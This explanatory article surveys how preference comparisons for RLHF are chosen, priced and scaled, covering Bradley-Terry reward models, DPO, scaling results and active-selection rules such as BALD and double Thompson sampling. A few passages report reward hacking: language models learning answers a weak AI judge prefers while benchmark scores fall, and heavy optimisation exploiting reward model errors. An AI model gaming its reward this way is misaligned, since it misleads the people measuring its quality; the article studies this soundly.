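# Does choosing which comparisons humans label matter as much as collecting more labels?

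## What is chosen when people label comparisons?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency but does not make it helpful, truthful or safe, so developers train it further on human judgements. Usually, a labeller reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one. A prompt with its two answers is a comparison, and a collection of labelled comparisons is preference data. Training a model on such choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

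The modern form of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players by having contractors compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds. Comparing text takes much longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators spent about 419 seconds choosing between two long answers to a deliberately hard question, or about 116 hours per thousand labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample budget of 50 cents per human label and 5 cents per label from a language model guided by human examples. At those prices, 100,000 human labels cost 50,000 dollars, which raises the question of whether fewer, well-chosen comparisons would be enough.

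### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The labeller prefers GPT-4's answer. The label records only that preference, not the reason for it, which may have been the right name, the caveat or just the fuller sentence.

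The next step fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Developers usually build one by removing the last layer of a language model and putting a layer with one output in its place. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

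Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these chances, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

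Training then adjusts the reward model to give the labellers' choices the highest possible probability. Suppose the model scores the Ramaphosa answer one point above the Zuma answer, and the labeller picks Ramaphosa. The model gave that choice a 73% chance, so the loss (minus the natural logarithm of that chance) is 0.31. Had the labeller picked Zuma, the loss would have been 1.31, and the correction to the score difference would have been 2.7 times as large. A label that the model already predicts with near certainty therefore barely changes the model, unless the label comes out the other way. Much of the case for choosing which comparisons to label starts from this fact.

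The formula also allows for labellers to disagree. If two labellers each prefer the better answer 73% of the time, independently of one another, they agree on only 61% of comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports 72.6% agreement among the contractors who labelled the training data, a team of about 40 chosen through a screening test. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better.

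The language model then writes answers to new prompts, and the fitted reward model scores them in place of the labellers. A reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it trained on. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. Developers can then repeat the cycle with comparisons between on-policy answers, which are answers written by the current version of the language model.

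Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective just described, reward minus a penalty for drift, and solved for the language model that maximizes it. In that solution the reward of an answer depends on how much more probable the answer has become since training began, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so the shared term cancels:

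$$r_A - r_B = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula turns the procedure into one classification problem. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

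Unlike comparisons, instruction data consist of prompts with one answer each, which the model learns to imitate. The InstructGPT project used both, with demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and comparisons for 33,000. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Someone selecting instruction data can read the answer before deciding whether to use it, but a comparison has to be selected for labelling before anyone has judged which answer is better.

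### Prompts, pairs, labellers and what to keep

A person or an algorithm has to choose which prompts to use. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates and allowed at most 200 prompts per user, which stopped heavy users from dominating the data. An algorithm can also rank prompts, for example by the language model's uncertainty about its answers.

Each prompt then needs two answers, and there can be many possible pairs. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer every prompt, which made 435 possible pairs per prompt, and sent one of those pairs for labelling. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. Those comparisons overlapped heavily, and when the team shuffled them into the dataset as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted after one pass. The number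 of comparisons can therefore overstate how much information a dataset contains.

The choice of labeller matters as well. One approach in the survey by Liu and colleagues multiplies the score difference between two answers by a reliability factor for each person. With a difference of 1, a labeller with factor 2 prefers the better answer 88% of the time, and one with factor 0.5 only 62%, so the same comparison is more informative when the first person labels it. This approach treats disagreement as error, but people also disagree because they want different things. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of labellers, accuracy fell from 72.4% on those groups to 69.6% on others. Replacing people with an AI judge, a language model or reward model that labels comparisons, is a bigger change, and most experiments on choosing comparisons do this.

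The last decision is whether to filter the data by discarding some examples after labelling. Filtering shortens training, but by then developers have already paid for the labels. Active selection reduces the number of labels needed, because an algorithm uses what the model has learned so far to decide which comparisons people label.

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) filters UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by an AI judge. It uses several scoring models to measure the margin by which each chosen answer outscored the rejected one. Models trained with DPO on the 10% of pairs with the clearest margins scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares answers, than models trained on the full set. This is a good result for training, but it is little help in deciding how to spend a labelling budget, because the margin can't be calculated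 until a label shows which answer was chosen.

Some methods that look like active selection also need many labels. One baseline in Melikidze and colleagues pairs the best of the 30 answers with the worst. It trains on a single pair per prompt, but a judge has to assess all 30 answers to find it, compared with two answers for a random pair.

### Why random choice is the baseline

A random baseline is the same number of comparisons, drawn at random from the same pool, with the same labelling and training. Without it, a study in which 5,000 picked comparisons beat a standard dataset of 60,000 can't show that the picking was the reason. The pool may have held better answers than the standard dataset, the labeller may have been better, or the model may have needed no more than 5,000 comparisons of any kind. A random 5,000 from the same pool would share these advantages, so any difference between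 the picked and random sets would come from the picking.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random selection with other rules for picking pairs. They varied only the picking rule and the AI judge, and held fixed the prompts, the starting model, the way it generated answers and the training budget. Random selection did well, which they attribute to a capable model having written all the candidates, so that a random draw already contained plenty of useful variety. In early work, Christiano and colleagues found that picking clips on which several reward models disagreed did worse on some tasks than picking at random.

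Random choice also takes very little computing. The selection rule in Oh and colleagues took about 20 times as long as random choice for each cycle of labelling and updating. That extra time may matter little if a person needs seven minutes per label. But if an AI judge labels for a fraction of a cent, choosing the comparisons could easily cost more than the labels it saves.

The benefit of choosing comparisons can be measured as the labels saved for the same result or as the improvement for the same number of labels. Suppose random comparisons give a reward model 70% accuracy at 10,000 labels, 72% at 20,000 and 73% at 40,000. If 10,000 chosen comparisons also reach 72%, selection has gained two points, or saved 10,000 labels. If 20,000 chosen comparisons reach 73%, it has gained only one point but saved 20,000 labels. The flatter the curve, the larger the saving looks beside the gain, so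 a method that needs a fraction of the data may improve accuracy by only about a point at the same number of labels. Run-to-run noise also matters more where the curve is flat. Because of such noise, Melikidze and colleagues disregard differences below 0.008 on their average of general benchmarks (on a scale from 0 to 1).

### What counts as a better result

Reward model accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer labeled as better. Accuracy is easy to measure, but the purpose of a reward model is to improve a language model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder variant of the test, in which the reward model must find the one correct answer among four. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the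 quality of their picks. In PPO training, however, reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good language models. Some high-scoring reward models helped little because they were built from a different starting model than the language model being trained. For example, reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct did poorly at training Tulu 3, although both models descend from the same Llama base model. So a rule for selecting comparisons could raise reward model accuracy by many points without improving the final language model.

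Part of the explanation is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a language model is likely to write, even if it ranks them correctly. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore do worse in the same training time than a much less accurate one that separates those answers more widely. Test comparisons also often contain answers unlike those the language model writes, so accuracy measured on them may not carry over to training.

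Win rate measures the language model itself. It is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to that of a reference model, often the same model before preference training. Ouyang and colleagues used human judges, but recent selection experiments mostly use AI judges. A model can learn to give answers that a weak judge prefers without getting better. When Oh and colleagues used a small reward model called DeBERTa as the judge, some models beat their starting versions more than 90% of the time, while their average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

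General benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics or following precise instructions, detect that kind of collapse. But they mostly measure skills, and a model can become more considerate or more honest without solving more mathematics problems.

The ranking of selection methods can even reverse depending on how they are measured. Melikidze and colleagues tested a fixed rule that always pairs an answer from a small Qwen 3 model with one from a large Qwen 3 model and takes the large model's answer as the winner, so no labeller is needed. Training with DPO on this data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.137, the most of any method they tried, while random pairs labelled by an AI judge raised it by 0.046. When the same two datasets were used to train reward models, the order reversed on RewardBench 2, where the fixed rule gained 0.100, the least of any method, and random pairs gained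 0.278. This is probably because the fixed rule only compares answers from the same two models, which gives a reward model little basis for judging answers from other sources.

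## How much does each additional label buy?

The value of choosing comparisons well depends on how much the same money would achieve if spent on extra comparisons chosen at random. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives an early estimate from OpenAI's work on summaries of Reddit posts. Paid labellers chose the better of two summaries about 65,000 times, which took thousands of hours. OpenAI then trained seven reward models, with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points of accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, while doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points.

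Accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, so each doubling adds the same gain but costs twice as much as the last. At 50 cents a label, going from 8,000 to 16,000 comparisons costs $4,000 and adds 1.1 points. Going from 64,000 to 128,000 would cost $32,000 for the same gain, if the trend holds that far.

The gain from doubling the number of comparisons varies between tasks. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained models to answer questions by searching the web, and people compared the answers along with their sources. Doubling the number of comparisons, up to about 16,000, added 1.8 points to reward model accuracy, while doubling the number of parameters added only 0.4. More data helped more than a bigger model, the reverse of the result for summaries, perhaps because the WebGPT team had fewer comparisons and larger models, of up to 175 billion parameters.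 When crowdworkers judged which chatbot reply was more helpful, doubling the comparisons added about one point.

The trend can't continue forever, because people disagree. In the summary project, researchers agreed on 73% of comparisons. If all pairs were equally hard, each researcher would pick the better summary 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), and even a perfect reward model would match one person's labels only 84% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was approaching the accuracy of a single person when trained on all the data. Raising accuracy from 73% to 84% at 1.1 points per doubling would take ten more doublings, or about 65 million comparisons.

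### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

All these estimates are of reward model accuracy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, instead measured how much the final answers improved, using an AI judge rather than people to label comparisons. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of an answer. For each of 1,000 prompts, a small language model wrote 600 answers, which they split into 300 pairs for the judge to label. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

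To test a reward model, they had it pick the best of N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N as high as 8,192. The judge then scored the picks. A large N helps at first, but it also gives a flawed reward model more chances to choose a bad answer that it overrates. The team therefore recorded the gain in true quality at the best N for each reward model. With M comparisons, the gain closely followed

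$$\text{gain} \approx a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation between dataset sizes. A curve proportional to $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, while growth with $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3% and growth with $M$ itself 57.1%. When the judge's labels included random errors, which reversed about a third of them, $\log M$ fitted the smallest model slightly better. The evidence for very slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root.

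Whatever the constants in the formula, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000. The last doubling, from 150,000 to 300,000, adds about three quarters as much improvement as the first, from 600 to 1,200, but takes 250 times as many labels. Returns therefore diminish a little faster than in the early studies, where every doubling added the same amount.

The explanation offered by Aouad and colleagues starts from a simple model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. The best of 100 draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. A hundred times as many answers therefore adds only 1.4 standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they reveal nothing about any others. Even someone who used the labels perfectly could do no better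 than choose the best answer among those compared. This gives an upper limit on the gain:

$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a new prompt.

The gain also depends on how far training moves the language model from its starting point. If K measures that distance, the gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Extra labels are wasted if the penalty for drift holds the language model too close to its starting point, but with too few labels, further drift mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues had seen this happen when human judges rated summaries, which improved under light training against the reward model and got worse under heavy training. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in proportion to $\log M$.

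These results apply less to chosen comparisons than to random ones. The proof assumes that someone fixes the pairs without any information about the answers' quality, so it doesn't cover active selection. The experiment also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Spreading those 600 comparisons over 600 prompts might have given a much better result at that size. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human labels and full training of a language model to later work.

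### Gains that stay within one dataset

The early studies tested reward models on comparisons from the same collection they trained on. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) also used a test from another source. It trained models on four public datasets: UltraFeedback, labelled by an AI judge, and HH-RLHF, LMSYS and SafeRLHF, labelled mostly by people. More training data raised accuracy on each dataset's own test comparisons. The gains were largest on SafeRLHF, at 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling of the data depending on the model, and larger models generally gained less per doubling than smaller ones.

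On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. About 10,000 examples were often enough. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. In one case, 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

Shen and colleagues also measured how much of each dataset was needed to reach 95% of its final accuracy on its own test. HH-RLHF needed only 10% to 25% of its comparisons, whereas SafeRLHF needed at least half. The 95% threshold is too lenient to show that most of HH-RLHF is redundant. If the final accuracy is 70%, 95% of it is 66.5%, and at 1.1 points per doubling, the missing 3.5 points would take about three doublings. A developer who stopped there would give up most of the accuracy that the remaining labels could add.

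Accuracy also doesn't reflect some effects of bad labels. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels at random, most reward models kept more than 90% of their accuracy. But their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, so they usually still scored the better answer higher, but by a smaller margin. Razin and colleagues' result on narrow score differences suggests that training a language model with such reward models would be slow, even if their accuracy is good.

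### Tens of millions of comparisons

There is now enough public preference data to test the effect of volume on a much larger scale. For Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking. Language models had written the prompts or answers in over 99% of them. People fully checked fewer than 500,000.

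The checking began with eight rounds that combined human and AI labels. Fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled a small set, using search engines and AI assistants but making the final decisions themselves. A group of language models labelled a larger set, given similar human-labelled comparisons as examples. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human ones, and searched the public pool for pairs resembling its mistakes to use in the next round. A later stage covered tens of millions of pairs with no people involved. It relied mainly on agreement between the original labels, AI judges and two reward models, one of them trained only on human-checked data.

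The team trained reward models on an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million comparisons, with and without this checking. The table gives their average benchmark scores as the data grew.

| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, unchecked | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Checked by AI only | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Checked with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
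| Same, plus rejected pairs with labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons in the later stage left the reward model no better than the one at the start. With checked comparisons, that stage brought the largest gains. More data also didn't help when Liu and colleagues pooled almost all the popular open preference datasets. The combined data scored 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 of the best single dataset.

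Much of the benefit seems to come from better labels rather than better choice of pairs. In a separate test limited to the first round, the team drew extra pairs at random. Filtering them with AI labels alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with human labels raised it by 2.3. The labelling procedure also made a large difference. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Giving them notes on the task and on what a good answer needed raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, with search engines and other tools, raised it to 74.2. The comparisons in these three tests differed, but reward models trained on them beforehand scored within 0.6 points of each other. The 0.4-point gain from the plainest labels could therefore be noise, but the 3.2-point gain from the full procedure is too large for that.

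Returns diminish even for checked data. A reward model with 8 billion parameters had already passed the previous best open model, which had 70 billion, after training on 290,000 comparisons, or 1.8% of the 16 million. Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer might reasonably stop once another million checked comparisons adds less than about 0.3 points. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained against the best of the finished reward models averaged 40.9 on four benchmarks of open-ended answers, compared with 34.4 for one trained against an earlier Skywork reward model. But that test compared finished reward models, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from using more comparisons.

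Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, built 15 million comparisons without paying for labels. They paired two answers to the same question on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and counted the one with more net votes as preferred. The source of the comparisons made a difference even at equal volume. In an initial test with 800,000 comparisons from each of three sites, those from Stack Exchange gave a RewardBench score of 84.4, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora.

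The team trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and tracked their loss on test comparisons. With more data, models of every size got better at spotting answers with planted errors and polished answers that missed the question. On mathematics, code and factual knowledge, where an answer can be checked, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently. The smallest model didn't improve on any of these tests, and the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder ones. None of the models kept improving at predicting the general preferences of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4.

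Part of the reason is style. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of comparisons where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. Further data slowly raised accuracy on the second group and left the first roughly unchanged. Most of the later comparisons were therefore teaching the model about the less common case, which suggests that a different mix might have taught it sooner. However, a judge that still favours longer answers will rate the model lower once it stops favouring them.

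The effect appeared when the reward models picked the best of 256 answers from a fixed language model. On AlpacaEval, where the AI judge tended to favour long answers, the largest reward model did best after 600,000 comparisons. On Arena Hard, another AI-judged benchmark, whose instructions ask for concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million. The value of the other 9.4 million comparisons therefore depends on whether longer answers are better.

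Free votes can also make paid labels more useful. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2, a set of about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators. Using the model to pick among 64 answers gave a score of 65.9 on Arena Hard. Training it on the Stack Exchange votes first raised the score to 70.3. Training on about 100,000 AI-labelled comparisons from UltraFeedback, without the votes, gave 67.9. With a dataset of about 800,000 comparisons, the benefit of the votes shrank from 4.4 points to 2.2.

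### What a saving in labels is worth

These rates make it possible to convert a saving in labels into points of accuracy. As an illustration, take a selection method that needs only a sixth as many labels as random choice, a saving like the one Melikidze and colleagues report for ActiveUltraFeedback. Six is about 2.6 doublings, because $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$. At the 1.1 points per doubling that Stiennon and colleagues found, the saving is worth

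$$1.1 \times \log_2 6 \approx 2.8 \text{ points}$$

At the WebGPT rate of 1.8 points per doubling, it would add 4.7 points. A method that improves accuracy by one point with the same number of labels is equivalent to collecting 1.9 times as many random labels at the first rate, or 1.5 times as many at the WebGPT rate.

The money saved depends on who does the labelling. Replacing 60,000 random comparisons with 10,000 chosen ones saves 25,000 dollars at 50 cents a label, but only 2,500 dollars at the 5 cents that Liu and colleagues assume for an AI label. Where accuracy has stopped rising by 10,000 examples, as it often had on RewardBench, 10,000 random comparisons would do as well as 60,000, so the same money could be saved without a selection method.

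The same arithmetic gives a rough way to compare choosing comparisons with labelling them more carefully. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 tests, the full labelling procedure produced a score 2.8 points higher than plain human labels did, which equals the gain from the sixfold saving at the lower rate. The two figures come from different tests, so the exact match is a coincidence, but their similar size suggests that a developer with money to spend should consider better labels as well as more of them.

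## How does an algorithm pick the comparisons to label?

To save labels, an algorithm has to estimate how much labeling a comparison would improve the reward model before anyone labels it. Active selection algorithms usually make this estimate with a reward model trained on the labels collected so far. The formula that scores each candidate comparison is called the acquisition rule.

### The selection loop

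Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, ran a typical loop on summaries of Reddit posts, using the human labels that Stiennon and colleagues had collected:

1. Build a pool of comparisons. Theirs held almost 93,000, with the labels hidden from the algorithm.
2. Label a first batch of 320 and train a reward model on it.
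3. Score every comparison left in the pool.
4. Send the 320 best for labelling, which in this experiment meant revealing the stored labels.
5. Add the new labels to the training data, retrain the reward model from scratch and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Most projects label comparisons in batches so that labellers don't have to wait for a retrained model after every answer. In theory, labelling one comparison at a time would be better, because each label changes the scores of the others.

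A language model can generate the candidate comparisons as they are needed. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), a small language model wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm chose one of the 4,950 possible pairs to label. No stored dataset has labels for all those pairs, so the team used a reward model to simulate a human labeller.

Scoring a large pool with a large model would be slow, so both teams kept the language model fixed and trained only small networks on top of it. The language model converts each text once into a list of numbers, called features. Every later round of training and scoring uses these stored features.

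### Comparisons with an uncertain outcome

The simplest rule picks the comparisons whose outcome the reward model predicts least confidently. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a labeller prefers the first answer with probability $p$, one label carries this much information about the score difference:

$$\text{information} = p(1-p)$$

When two answers have equal scores, $p$ is 50% and the information is 0.25. The information falls to 0.197 when the scores differ by 1, 0.105 when they differ by 2 and 0.045 when they differ by 3. If 100 people labelled the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference would be about 0.2 for answers with equal scores and 0.47 for answers 3 points apart. The pair 3 points apart would need about 550 labels to match the precision of 100 labels on the equal pair.

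Uncertainty sampling chooses the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50%, which are those with the smallest estimated score difference. (Some methods look for large quality gaps instead.) Its weakness is that a prediction near 50% can have two causes. The model may not have learned enough to judge the pair, or it may have learned that people are evenly split. More labels help in the first case but achieve little in the second. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) cites earlier demonstrations in which such rules kept returning to noisy examples. This is a serious drawback for preference data because labellers often disagree.

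### Doubt that a label can remove

The doubt that more labels would remove is model uncertainty. A common way to measure it is to train an ensemble, which is several reward models fitted to the same labels from different random starting points. Where the labels settle a question, the models agree. Where the labels leave it open, their predictions tend to diverge. The expected information gain from a label is then

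$$\text{gain} = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

where $K$ is the number of models, $p_k$ is model $k$'s prediction, and $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy in bits. Entropy is 1 bit at 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. The first term is the uncertainty of the average prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual models.

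If every model predicts 50%, both terms equal 1 bit and the gain is zero, because neither answer would favour one model over another. If one model predicts 10% and another 90%, the average is still 50%, but each model has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. Whichever answer the labeller picks, one model becomes nine times as likely as the other.

| Predictions of two models | Average | Entropy of the average (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
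|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 40% and 60% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 10% and 90% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 50% and 70% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 79% and 99% | 89% | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Uncertainty sampling gives the first three rows the same score. Another common rule picks the pairs where the models' predictions vary most, and it scores the last two rows equally because the models are 20 points apart in both. But the label in the last row has three times the information gain, because a surprising label counts heavily against a model that predicts 99%.

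When disagreements are small, the gain is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the variance of the score difference across the models. A good comparison therefore has an uncertain outcome and a score difference that the models disagree about. Uncertainty sampling uses only $p(1-p)$.

Houlsby and colleagues called their version of this rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. It looks for the label that would most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Calculating this directly would mean refitting the model for every candidate and every possible label. But a label carries as much information about the parameters as the parameters carry about the label, so BALD can calculate the gain from predictions alone. They extended the method to preferences by treating each pair of items as a single input to a classifier.

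Training the ensemble takes the most computation. Melo and colleagues trained several small networks on one fixed language model. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) instead let a reward model's parameters vary only along a few directions and updated a probability distribution over those directions after each label. They could then draw as many reward models as they needed without training each one. On simulated control tasks, their method used labels at least as efficiently as ensembles and ran much faster, but they did not test it on language models.

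All of these estimates depend on the models disagreeing when they are likely to be wrong. Models in an ensemble can make the same mistakes if they are all built on one language model. When they do, they agree, so the estimated gain is small and the rule skips comparisons that would have corrected them.

### Covering every feature

Optimal design, a branch of statistics that predates language models, asks which set of comparisons would reveal the most in total. It usually assumes that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, so that training only has to find the weights. Let $z$ be the list of feature differences between the two answers in a comparison. The information matrix adds up what all the chosen comparisons contribute:

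$$M = \sum p(1-p)\, z z^\top$$

The D-optimal criterion picks the comparisons that maximize the determinant of $M$. A larger determinant means a smaller range of plausible weights.

Suppose there are only two features, accuracy and brevity, and nothing is known yet about how much either matters, so every $p$ is 50%. The answers in comparison A differ by one unit of accuracy, and those in comparison B differ by one unit of brevity. Each label on A adds 0.25 to the accuracy entry of the matrix, and each label on B adds 0.25 to the brevity entry. The determinant is the product of the two entries. Four labels on A give 1 × 0 = 0, because they provide no information about brevity. Three on A and one on B give 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19, and two on each give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest determinant possible with four labels. After three labels on A and one on B, a fifth label would raise the determinant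 to 0.25 if it went to A and to 0.375 if it went to B.

The factor $p(1-p)$ stops the criterion from always choosing the most different answers. Suppose brevity has a weight of 3. Answers one unit apart in brevity then differ in score by 3, and a label on them adds 0.045 to the brevity entry. Answers two units apart differ in score by 6. Their squared feature difference is four times as large, but the outcome is so predictable that the label adds only 0.01. Some designs leave out the factor, which avoids estimating $p$. They would rate the second comparison four times as informative as the first, when it is less than a quarter as informative. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) criticizes them for this.

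Finding the best set of a given size is a hard combinatorial problem, but *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that repeatedly adding the comparison that most increases the logarithm of the determinant comes close to the best set. This works because each comparison increases the logarithm less the more comparisons the set already contains. The paper also cites a 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which implies that if the factor $p(1-p)$ is left out, a D-optimal design also minimizes the largest uncertainty about any single comparison in the pool, a goal known as G-optimality.

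Designs of this kind can be ready before labelling starts. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) does this for labellers who rank several answers at once. Labelling then doesn't have to pause while a model retrains. But the design can't be adjusted based on the labels, for example if they show that one feature hardly matters.

### Looking for good answers

Some information about a reward model is more useful than other information. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) describes a method for asking clinicians which of two treatment outcomes is better. The method measures information gain only about the share of patients for whom treatment is preferable, because the decision to treat depends only on that share. A language model has to produce good answers, so by similar reasoning it is more useful to learn about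 the answers that might be best.

Double Thompson sampling does this with an ensemble. For each prompt, it draws one reward model at random and takes the answer that model scores highest. It then draws a second model and takes that model's favourite:

$$y_1 = \arg\max_y r_k(y), \qquad y_2 = \arg\max_y r_{k'}(y)$$

Here $r_k$ and $r_{k'}$ are the two models' scores. If both models choose the same answer, the algorithm redraws the second model. Dwaracherla and colleagues used an ensemble of ten small networks, and their algorithm took a random answer instead after 30 failed attempts.

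Suppose seven of the ten networks score answer A highest, two score B highest and one scores C highest. Double Thompson sampling then shows the labeller A against B 64% of the time, A against C 31% and B against C 5%. Now add an answer D that all ten networks score as poor, though their scores for it vary widely. A rule based on disagreement between networks might well choose D, since the label would reduce the uncertainty about how poor it is. Double Thompson sampling would almost never choose D, because no network scores it highest.

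Dwaracherla and colleagues compared double Thompson sampling with a rule called infomax, which picks the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the ensemble. With the simulated labeller, infomax did very well in early rounds but later fell far behind. They suggest that it kept choosing informative pairs whether or not the information helped to find good answers. However, the reward model learns less about ranking bad answers under double Thompson sampling, which could matter if later training moves the language model towards answers that the ensemble never rated highly.

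### Batches full of near-duplicates

Most acquisition rules score each comparison as if it were the only one about to be labelled, so they can pick redundant comparisons when choosing a batch. For the pair on which two models predicted 10% and 90%, the first label gives 0.53 bits of information. A second person's label on the same pair adds only 0.21 bits, because the first has already shown which model is probably right. But the rule scores both copies at 0.53, so it would choose the second copy over a fresh comparison that would add 0.4 bits. The same problem arises with two different comparisons if their labels would help answer the same question.

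Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) demonstrated the problem in *BatchBALD* with pictures of handwritten digits. They put three slightly different copies of every picture in the pool and let BALD choose ten at a time, and it did worse than random choice. In Melo and colleagues' experiment, the first batch BALD picked contained some Reddit posts more than ten times, each time with a different pair of summaries.

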